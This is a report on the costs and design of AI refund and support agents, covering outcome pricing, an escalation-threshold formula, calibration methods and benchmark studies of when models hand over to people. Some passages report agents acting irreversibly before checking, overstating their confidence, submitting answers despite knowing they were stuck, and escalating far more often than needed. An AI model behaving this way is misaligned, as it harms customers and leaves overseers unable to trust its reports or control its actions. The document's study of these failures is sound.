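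| The customer asks for more help, Fin requests details under an optional setting, and the customer stops replying | Yes, $0.99 |
| A person finishes a Zendesk conversation | No |

Sher gives the details for Fin, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports Zendesk's rule. Besides paying for the clerk, the retailer could owe either nothing or $0.99 under Fin's terms for sending the clerk the same injury claim, depending on whether it wrote the instruction as a general rule or as the end of a procedure.

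In a November 2026 press release, Zendesk announced plans with unlimited staff accounts and an "Outcome Budget" from which buyers pay for completed work. Zendesk itself evaluates whether each outcome counts, which gives it some control over how much it charges. Buyers should therefore compare a sample of the charges with what happened to their own customers.

These prices cover a whole conversation, so they are not directly comparable with the invented $0.40 for judging a damage claim. But even if the retailer paid the full price for that one step, the agent would cost less than the clerk. Assuming the same 92 per cent accuracy, each claim would cost $5.79 at Fin's price and $6.80 at Zendesk's, compared with $7.80 for the clerk.

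The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen steeply since 2022, but agents process more text per case than simple chatbots did. A buyer who pays per outcome may see little of the saving. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom staff explain that prices based on the cost of running a model lead to arguments about the supplier's margin. They say customers instead compare Fin with what a person costs them per resolution. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk has also encouraged buyers to think of agents as "a unit of labor". A retailer that runs its own agent would benefit directly from cheaper models, but even a free model would take only 40 cents off the $5.20 cost of a damage claim.

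### Costs that are easy to leave out

The largest cost missing from a comparison is usually the cost of mistakes, because it does not appear on the supplier's bill. Sher confirms that Fin counts a conversation as resolved when a customer gets an answer and leaves frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. An honest customer who gives up after a wrong refusal could cost the retailer the $0.99 fee as well as future orders. If a fraudster thanked the agent for a refund, Fin would count the conversation as a confirmed resolution.

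Fixed fees are more visible but still easy to miss. Macha's *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?* (2026), a post from another software supplier, calculates that a team with ten staff accounts on Intercom's middle plan and 2,000 resolutions a month would pay about $2,830. That is $1.42 per resolution, over 40 per cent more than the advertised price. A firm should include the account fees in the comparison only if it buys the accounts in order to use Fin.

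Staff savings per task can also be smaller than the average staff cost. If half of the damage claims cost $4 of a clerk's time and half cost $8, the average is $6. An agent that takes only the easy half saves $4 a claim, and the average for the clerks' remaining claims rises to $8. The retailer saves no cash until it reduces paid hours or gives the clerks other useful work.

A business that uses an agent also has to keep enough people available for the cases the agent passes on. PYMNTS reports that a California law taking effect in January 2027 will give businesses with revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to connect a customer to a member of staff or arrange to phone back. Each violation can cost the business up to $5,000.

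Set-up costs can extend well beyond the step being automated. In the early 1900s, AT&T, the American telephone company, knew the limits of connecting calls by hand, and automatic equipment was already in development. Yet in the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Manual switching had shaped its equipment, prices, accounting and billing, so replacing the operators meant changing all of these. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, present the company's history as a cautionary tale. In Burnham's article, Shahidi similarly says that the costs of adopting AI exceed the gains until a firm reaches a threshold.

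Finally, a clerk may need to do some easy cases to stay good at hard ones. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. If this applies to damage claims, the retailer may have to keep giving its clerks some ordinary claims at $7.80 each, even after the agent can handle them for $5.20.

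## How sure must an agent be before it acts without asking?

At the invented refund desk, a damage claim costs $5.20 if the agent decides every claim and $7.80 if a clerk does. The retailer's savings from combining the two depend on where it sets the escalation threshold.

### The rule

Let p be the agent's chance of being right about a claim and q the clerk's chance of being right about the same claim. The cost of a review is c, and L is still the cost of a mistake. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it escalates, the retailer pays the clerk and still bears the clerk's mistakes, which comes to c + (1 − q)L. The agent should therefore escalate when

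(1 − p)L > c + (1 − q)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < q − c/L

so the threshold is q − c/L. The agent's running cost of $0.40 drops out because the retailer has already spent it by the time the agent has an estimate.

| Situation | q | c | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage claim | 0.97 | $6 | $60 | 0.87 |
| The clerk is never wrong | 1.00 | $6 | $60 | 0.90 |
| A mistake costs little | 0.97 | $6 | $15 | 0.57 |
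| A mistake costs a lot | 0.97 | $6 | $600 | 0.96 |
| Clerks are scarce, which adds $6 to each review | 0.97 | $12 | $60 | 0.77 |

When a mistake costs $15, the agent should act even if it is only slightly more than 50 per cent sure, because the clerk's time costs almost half as much as the mistake. If a mistake costs less than about $6.19, the threshold is negative and the agent should never ask. The threshold stays below q however large L becomes, so an agent should not have to be 99 per cent certain if the clerk who would take over is right 97 per cent of the time.

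The threshold applies to each claim separately. An agent that keeps every claim above 0.87 will be right about far more than 87 per cent of them, since most will be well above the threshold. If a retailer lowered the threshold until the agent was right about only 87 per cent of the claims it kept, the agent would be keeping many that a clerk could decide at lower total cost.

### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

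The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it, and showed how the system's error rate relates to the share of cases it rejects. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for two possible answers. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the system should answer only when one answer has a probability above 0.8. At the refund desk, a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, so the threshold is the 0.90 shown in the table for a clerk who is never wrong.

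In the experiments reported in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), language models differed widely in when they chose to escalate. The paper proves that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the reviewer is perfect and the agent is perfectly calibrated. It also proves that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the refund agent overstates its chances by ten percentage points, a threshold set at 0.87 is effectively 0.77.

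The agent's estimates only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the right side of the threshold. At the refund desk, reporting 0.99 when the true chance is 0.95 does no harm, because both are above the threshold. But if the agent reports 0.90 when the true chance is 0.80, it keeps a claim that it should have passed on.

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for rejection, whatever happens next. Research on "learning to defer", which began with papers such as *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), also accounts for the expert who takes over. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as a penalty if the expert is wrong plus a fee for consulting the expert, which is the same as (1 − q)L + c. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained the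 model and the deferral rule together on samples of the expert's decisions, so that the model could complement the expert. A retailer that rents a finished model cannot retrain it this way, but it can still choose when to defer.

The expert's accuracy also varies from case to case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that automation means deciding which cases to give to the algorithm, and that doing this well requires estimates of both human and machine error on each case. If a photograph is blurred, the clerk may be as likely to misread it as the agent, so escalating it would gain little.

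### What the combined design costs

Suppose the agent keeps 80 per cent of damage claims and is right about 97 per cent of those. It escalates the other 20 per cent, on which it would have been right 72 per cent of the time, so its accuracy across all claims would have been 92 per cent. The average cost per claim depends on how well the clerks handle the harder claims that the agent escalates.

| Part of the cost | Clerks right on 97% of escalated claims | Clerks right on 85% |
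|---|---|---|
| Running the agent on every claim | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Mistakes on the 80% it keeps (80% × 3% × $60) | $1.44 | $1.44 |
| Clerks' time on the other 20% (20% × $6) | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Clerks' mistakes on that 20% | $0.36 | $1.80 |
| Total per claim | $3.40 | $4.84 |

In the better case, the combination makes as few mistakes as a clerk working alone, at less than half the cost. But the retailer measured its clerks' 97 per cent accuracy on all claims, and escalated claims are harder than average. If clerks are right about only 85 per cent of them, four-fifths of the saving disappears. At 82 per cent none is left, because the clerks are then only ten points better than the agent, and that improvement is worth exactly the $6 a review costs. The retailer should therefore measure q on escalated claims.

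Most handovers will look unnecessary afterwards, because the agent's own answer would have been right on 72 per cent of the escalated claims. But leaving these claims to the agent would cost an average of $16.80 each in mistakes (28 per cent of $60), while sending them to a clerk, who is right 97 per cent of the time, costs $7.80. The fact that clerks often reach the same answer as the agent is therefore not in itself a reason for a manager to lower the threshold.

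### When reviewers are busy

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay to later cases in the penalty for escalating, so the confidence an agent needs to act without asking falls as the review queue grows. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each period of waiting. If reviews were immediate, the confidence threshold would be 0.75. When the reviewer finishes a case in only 35 per cent of periods, the threshold is at most 0.69, even with an empty queue.

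The refund desk can approximate this by adding a charge to c when clerks are busy. The extra $6 in the earlier table lowers the threshold from 0.87 to 0.77, so the agent keeps claims it would normally pass on. The lower threshold is right only while clerks are short. If they are always overloaded, the retailer can compare the cost of the mistakes it is accepting with the cost of hiring another clerk.

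When there are too few clerks to review every claim below the threshold, the least certain claims are not always the most urgent. The benefit of escalating a claim is (q − p)L − c. A claim with p = 0.50 and L = $60 gains $22.20 from review, but one with p = 0.90 and L = $600 gains $36. The clerk should review the $600 claim first, even though the agent is much surer of it.

The retailer can also make reviews cheaper by asking people about only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, had a language model assess them all, and chose which to put to human reviewers as well. On about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, they predicted the final scores about as well as with full human reviews, using 20 to 30 per cent of the human input. If a clerk could settle a damage claim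 with the same accuracy by answering one question for $2, the threshold would rise to about 0.94, and the agent should ask more often.

### An experiment on dividing cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) provides the best evidence on where to set this threshold. The researchers asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. The model had no internet access, and the researchers calibrated its estimates.

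Their method depends on V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is higher than that, a person should decide; otherwise the AI should. V(x) corresponds to q, except that the team measured it separately at each level of the AI's confidence.

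In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for every correct answer, with a chance of a further prize for accurate probabilities. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 per cent. But when the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 0.5, and so could only guess, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following it. The best design was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and people decide the rest.

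In September 2024, the team tested this and four other designs on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when sure, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
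| The AI decides when sure, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide all of them with AI help. Showing people the AI's estimates for the cases they kept made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that people used confident estimates poorly mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. People also put in less effort when the AI's estimates were confident, though this only slightly affected the quality of their judgements.

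The design maximises accuracy but doesn't account for the cost of people's time. At the refund desk's prices, a person would need to be at least ten points more accurate than the AI to be worth asking. Participants were 12 points more accurate than the AI when its estimate was 0.5, so only statements on which it was close to guessing would have justified a $6 review. Trained clerks would probably do better than these participants, who were amateurs and spent an average of 47 seconds per statement. The retailer could test this by showing its clerks the agent's estimates on settled claims and measuring V(x) for them.

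The team also estimated what a newer model would change. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, use web access to assess 5,000 of the statements. They then combined its estimates with the V(x) they had measured in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
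| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still take about one case in seven but add almost nothing to accuracy. At the refund desk's prices, those reviews would cost 83 cents per case and prevent about 20 cents' worth of mistakes, so it would be better to let Sol decide every case. No participant worked with Sol, so the estimate relies on people responding to Sol's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. When the team checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test.

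### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

The formula requires trustworthy estimates of p. If the retailer doubts them, it can set the threshold from old claims with known answers and get a statistical guarantee on the error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For the refund desk, it could work like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among the claims the agent keeps, say 5 per cent, and an acceptable risk that the guarantee is wrong, also 5 per cent.
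2. Take 1,000 settled claims that nobody used to build or adjust the agent, and record its answer and confidence on each.
3. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from strictest to most lenient.
4. At each threshold, count the mistakes among the claims the agent would keep, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for luck in the sample.
5. Stop at the first threshold whose bound is above 5 per cent, and use the one before it.

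| Threshold | Claims kept | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.87 | 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 880 | 40 | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The retailer would choose 0.87. It would reject 0.80 even though the observed error rate was below 5 per cent, because the true rate could plausibly exceed that. The upper bound depends heavily on the number of labelled claims. With only 100, an agent that kept 80 and got two wrong would have a lower observed error rate, 2.5 per cent, but an upper bound of nearly 8 per cent. *LEC* (2025) criticises such bounds as often too conservative, which makes agents escalate more cases than they need to.

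A guarantee on the error rate does not minimise cost, because someone still has to choose the 5 per cent, and the right figure depends on L and c. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) minimises cost directly for content moderation. A separate model estimates whether the moderator model is right, and the threshold is set using held-out cases, with review costs based on the reviewers' time and hourly pay. The retailer could find the cheapest threshold this way, then use Learn-Then-Test to check that its error rate is acceptable.

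The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all the claims the agent keeps. The agent could get half of the glassware claims wrong and still have an error rate below 5 per cent, if there are few of them. A retailer that cares about glassware needs enough labelled glassware claims to test the agent on them separately.

If the retailer skips the old claims and learns from escalations as they happen, it sees the right answer only for claims that the agent escalated. Suppose that the agent is right by luck on the first few claims it escalates with 90 per cent confidence. It then looks reliable at that level and stops escalating such claims, so no clerk ever discovers that it is often wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the agent's accuracy at each confidence level, which rises towards the observed rate as clerks review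 more claims.

Their experiments also show the danger of assuming that a confidence score is accurate. They asked small Qwen models each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. This worked fairly well on mathematics. On medical exam questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. Treating the score as the true probability of being right on those questions fell short of the ideal policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the best version of their learning method did.

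### Stopping midway and trying a stronger model

So far the agent has finished its work before deciding whether to escalate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a weaker model that can stop partway and pass the task to a stronger one. If r is the cost of the work it still has to do, the simplest rule is to escalate when

p < q − c/L + r/L

Here q is the stronger model's accuracy and c is the cost of calling it. The extra term raises the threshold because stopping saves the cost of the remaining work. For the refund agent, even the full $0.40 would raise the threshold by less than 0.01, but the term matters for a long investigation that costs several dollars to finish.

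This rule ignores the value of waiting. One more step may show whether the weaker model is on the right track. In Shaikh's simulation, the weaker model was right 60 per cent of the time and the stronger one 90 per cent. The simple rule required a probability of 0.83 at the first step, so it escalated 62 per cent of tasks almost immediately. The best policy set the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task and raised it to 0.75 only at the end. It escalated 40 per cent of tasks instead of 68 per cent, cost less and was more accurate. Each step cost little in this simulation, and escalating early can be better when steps cost more.

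Shaikh also tested early stopping on 257 programming tasks, with a small Qwen model as the junior and a larger one as the senior. The junior solved 62.3 per cent of the tasks alone. With early stopping, it handed 37 per cent of them to the senior, on average after 29 per cent of its work, and the pair solved 74.7 per cent. Together, the two models generated slightly less text than the junior alone. When the decision to hand over was made only after the junior had finished, they generated 41 per cent more text than the junior alone, with about the same accuracy as early stopping. These comparisons count words from both models equally, although the larger model's words cost more, so they understate the cost of calling the senior. The test used a constant threshold, so it is not evidence for the more elaborate policy in the simulation.

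The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior got wrong, so its overall accuracy of 80.9 per cent was a poor guide to how much it could help. A clerk's overall accuracy is likewise a poor guide to how well they handle hard claims.

At the refund desk, a stronger model placed between the agent and the clerk could save money, but only if it can escalate claims too. Suppose it costs $1 a claim and would decide 85 per cent of the agent's escalated claims correctly. If it decided them all, each would cost $10 including mistakes, more than the clerk's $7.80. If it kept only the half it is surer of, with 95 per cent accuracy, and passed the rest to the clerk, the average cost of a hard claim would fall to $6.40 ($1 for the model, $1.50 for its mistakes and $3.90 for the clerk). This assumes that the clerk still decides 97 per cent of the remaining claims correctly.

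More evidence can help as much as a better model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model that is unsure whether an answer is correct first searches the web, and flags the case for human review only if it is still unsure. The refund agent could similarly ask for another photograph. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model working on a task gives up if its confidence stays below one threshold, and answers early once it rises above another.

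### Unknown and extreme error costs

Firms seldom know L precisely. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this objection to cost-based rules in general. Uncertainty about L matters less when L is large relative to c. If the retailer is unsure whether a mistake costs $300 or $600, the threshold is 0.95 or 0.96, an unimportant difference. If it is unsure whether a mistake costs $15 or $30, the threshold is 0.57 or 0.77.

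A retailer that cannot estimate L can choose a threshold that seems sensible and calculate the loss it implies, using L = c/(q − threshold). A threshold of 0.95, for example, implies that each mistake loses $300. If that seems far too high for a lamp, the threshold is too high as well.

Different mistakes also have different costs. If wrongly paying a claim costs $45, wrongly refusing one costs $90, and the clerk is never wrong, the agent should pay only when the probability that paying is right is at least 0.87, and refuse only when the probability that refusing is right is at least 0.93. Separate thresholds can also help when the probability estimates are unreliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper that tested the idea on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is not the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a threshold for each class.

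The formula is least useful for very costly mistakes. If an error could cost $60,000, the threshold is 0.9699, so an agent with an estimated 98 per cent chance of being right should act alone. But if the true chance were 96 per cent, the expected loss would be $1,200 higher, two hundred times the cost of asking a clerk. Few firms have enough labelled cases of this kind to measure p that precisely. Expected loss is an average, so it is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the firm. For an injury claim, a rule that always sends the case to a person is safer than a threshold.

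### Repeated mistakes and unfamiliar cases

The rule treats each claim as independent of the others. But fraudsters who find a type of edited photograph that the agent always accepts could use it for 500 claims, costing the retailer $30,000, and the agent might be highly confident about every one. Reviewing one of those claims could expose the scheme, so a review can save far more than the cost of the single mistake it prevents. The retailer should therefore send clerks a random sample of the claims the agent is confident about, as well as the doubtful ones.

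Repeated mistakes also weaken the statistical guarantee. If 200 of the 1,000 labelled claims are near-copies from one fraud ring, they provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated claims, so the upper bound will be too optimistic.

The guarantee also depends on new claims resembling the labelled ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case: ambiguity, where the evidence fits more than one answer, and novelty, where the case is unlike those the model learned from. A confidence threshold is suited to ambiguity but can miss novelty. If the retailer starts selling battery-powered lamps, for example, the agent may confidently mistake a swollen battery for a design feature. A separate check could send claims about new products to clerks until enough of them have been labelled.

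Gradual changes are easier to handle because the retailer can recalibrate the agent's estimates on recent claims, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. When the model changes, the retailer has to run the new version on labelled claims and set the threshold again before letting it act alone, because an estimate of 0.87 may correspond to 90 per cent accuracy in one model and 80 per cent in its successor.

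## What should trigger a handover to a person?

A confidence threshold of 0.87 protects the refund desk only if the agent's confidence is lower when it might be wrong. If a customer reports an electric shock and the agent is 99 per cent sure that the lamp is merely cracked, the threshold will not send the case to a person. The desk therefore also needs hard triggers, which are rules in code that force escalation however confident the agent is.

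### Hard triggers

Six hard triggers would cover most of the cases that the desk should never leave to an agent.

| Trigger | How code detects it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Large sum | Compares the refund with a fixed limit | A fraudster splits one large claim into several small ones |
| Type of action | Checks the action against a list of permitted ones | A permitted action does harm, such as a reply that admits legal liability |
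| Missing data | Looks for empty fields, such as the order number or photograph | The field holds something useless, such as a picture of the floor |
| Repeated failure | Counts failed tool calls and repeated questions | The agent fails in a different way each time |
| Legal or safety words | Searches the message for words such as "lawyer", "fire" or "shock" | It misses "her hand went numb" and flags "shockingly ugly" |
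| Request for a person | Detects a button press or a phrase such as "speak to someone" | It misses "is anybody there?" |

The first four triggers rely on records and counts, but the last two depend on interpreting language, which word lists do badly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with 156 short scenarios in which an assistant had to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. A rule based on a few risky words and phrases agreed with human judges on 69.1 per cent of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models tested. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail, such as whether the user could undo a deletion, the rule changed its decision in only 9. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show how misleading an agreement score can be.

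The refund desk can combine a word list with the form the model fills in, and escalate if either indicates an injury. This will cause false alarms, and 100 a month would cost $600 in clerks' time. If overlooking an injury costs $60,000, the extra check is worth the expense as long as it catches at least one more injury every 100 months.

A limit on the claim amount is cruder than the threshold formula, but most firms cannot estimate accuracy on large claims precisely enough to use the formula. With a limit, clerks will see some large claims that the agent would have decided correctly.

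Code must check these triggers before an action takes effect. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The agents reported the problem, but by then the customer had no flight.

### Estimates of confidence

For claims that set off none of the hard triggers, the desk needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. There are several ways to get one, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that they are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly on another.

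The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability, as a percentage, that its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that states 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent each time would score 0.1875 on average.

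Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated its confidence as either about 25 per cent or more than 80 per cent. The questions included puzzles and facts that nobody could look up, so these scores may not carry over to damage claims, but they show that a retailer should test a cheap model's stated confidence before relying on it.

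Agents can be badly overconfident about longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77 per cent of the time but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated predictions. The refund agent could similarly look for reasons a claim might be false before it gives a percentage.

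A second method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the agent has to answer "accept" or "reject", software can read the probability of the word it chose. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes its confidence as a decimal. Software averages the ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by their probabilities, counting a 9 as 0.95 and an 8 as 0.85. If the model gives 9 a probability of 70 per cent and 8 a probability of 30 per cent, the result is 0.92.

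Many suppliers of leading models do not reveal these probabilities. The probabilities can also be misleading when the model explains its reasoning before giving its answer. After writing a paragraph in favour of payment, the model may give "accept" a probability close to 100%, even if its argument is wrong.

A third method, used by Saketos and colleagues, is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who had put each question to a model 50 times. On very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of the results, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. The retailer's error rate should be lower, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were unusually hard. But the method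 can't detect consistent mistakes in any model, so an agent that always misjudges glassware could give the same wrong answer every time and still appear reliable.

Running the refund agent five times would also raise the cost from $0.40 to $2.00 a claim. With two possible answers, five runs can only give 60, 80 or 100 per cent agreement, so a threshold of 87 per cent would require all five to match.

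A second model can check the first. Suppose each is right about 92 per cent of claims, and code passes a claim to a person whenever they disagree. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 15 per cent of claims, and fewer than 1 per cent of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If half of each model's mistakes were also made by the other, they would disagree on only 8 per cent, and more than 4 per cent of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. In a small comparison, Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

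Businesses also use signs of frustration as a trigger, such as capital letters, insults or a repeated question. A word list or a model can look for these signs, but they indicate the customer's mood rather than the agent's accuracy. An honest customer may accept a wrong refusal politely, and a fraudster may pretend to be angry. Frustration is a good reason to offer a clerk, but it isn't a probability that code can compare with a threshold of 0.87.

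Researchers have not established which estimate is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that disagree on whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better, and shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared. The retailer can test each method on its own settled claims and convert the raw figures into observed accuracy. If the agent was right on 88 per cent of the claims for which it stated 95 per cent confidence, the code should treat a stated 95 per cent as 88 per cent.

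### Can the agent decide when to escalate?

A simpler design lets the agent choose when to hand over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using four main sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

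In most runs, the model also received an accuracy figure, for example that a lender had approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. Every model escalated less as this figure rose, but some escalated far more readily than others. The researchers calculated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

The thresholds ranged from about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to above 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Above 100 per cent, the fitted trend implies that the model would escalate most cases even if it was certain to be right. Size and family were poor guides to a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 per cent. At the refund desk, a model with a threshold of 53 per cent would handle a claim itself if it had a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. The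 expected loss would be $24, compared with $7.80 if a clerk handled the claim.

The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one comment condition.

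Better instructions helped models decide when to escalate. In the next test, a mistake counted as four times as bad as an escalation, so the best policy was to escalate whenever the chance of being right was below 75 per cent. The table shows how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Help given to the model | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
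| Told the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allowed to reason longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better still. The team trained the Qwen model to read the accuracy figure, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of escalating. Its choices were then almost perfect, even on the film data, which the team had left out of training. But when the team removed the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 per cent. The model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and used it correctly in the arithmetic.

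The training had taught the model to apply the formula, not to judge its own accuracy. A line of code can apply the formula without training. The retailer should therefore have the agent supply an estimate, correct it using settled claims, and let code decide whether to escalate.

These results come mostly from models that were small or already old by late 2026. Every task had only two possible answers, and the runs with longer reasoning used just 50 cases per condition. The exact thresholds are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the results are a good reason to measure a new model's threshold before using the model.

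### Tests of newer models

Tests of newer models have found similar problems. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a small change in the other meant that it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models correctly handled 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act, but only 59 per cent of those where they should refuse or ask for clarification.

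They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, getting 67 per cent of those pairs right, and worst at handling conflicting evidence, where they got 28 per cent right. The second score is a bad sign for the refund desk, where a photograph may contradict the order. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool's output had already shown it to the agent. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at holding back.

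An agent must also notice that something is wrong before it can ask for a missing fact. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks that leading models could usually complete. They removed or blurred three to five necessary facts in each task and let the agent question a simulated colleague. With all the facts, the models completed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they completed 4 to 24 per cent.

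The drop is so large partly because missing a single fact was enough to fail a task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61 per cent of the missing facts and GPT-5.4 asked for 23 per cent. The GPT models seldom noticed that a fact was missing, while Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can help. A smaller Qwen model that was rewarded for useful questions got better at asking and completed more tasks. The improvement from training on database tasks carried over to programming tasks, and vice versa.

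Pochampally's October 2026 test is the most recent of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55 per cent of the scenarios where most of the human judges would have stopped, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 40 per cent. The judges were three computing students who often disagreed with each other, so these are not firm error rates.

A more useful result for a retailer is that all ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action for the same task in a separate test. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action. Even so, a retailer has to watch an agent work to learn how often it will escalate, rather than ask it what it would do.

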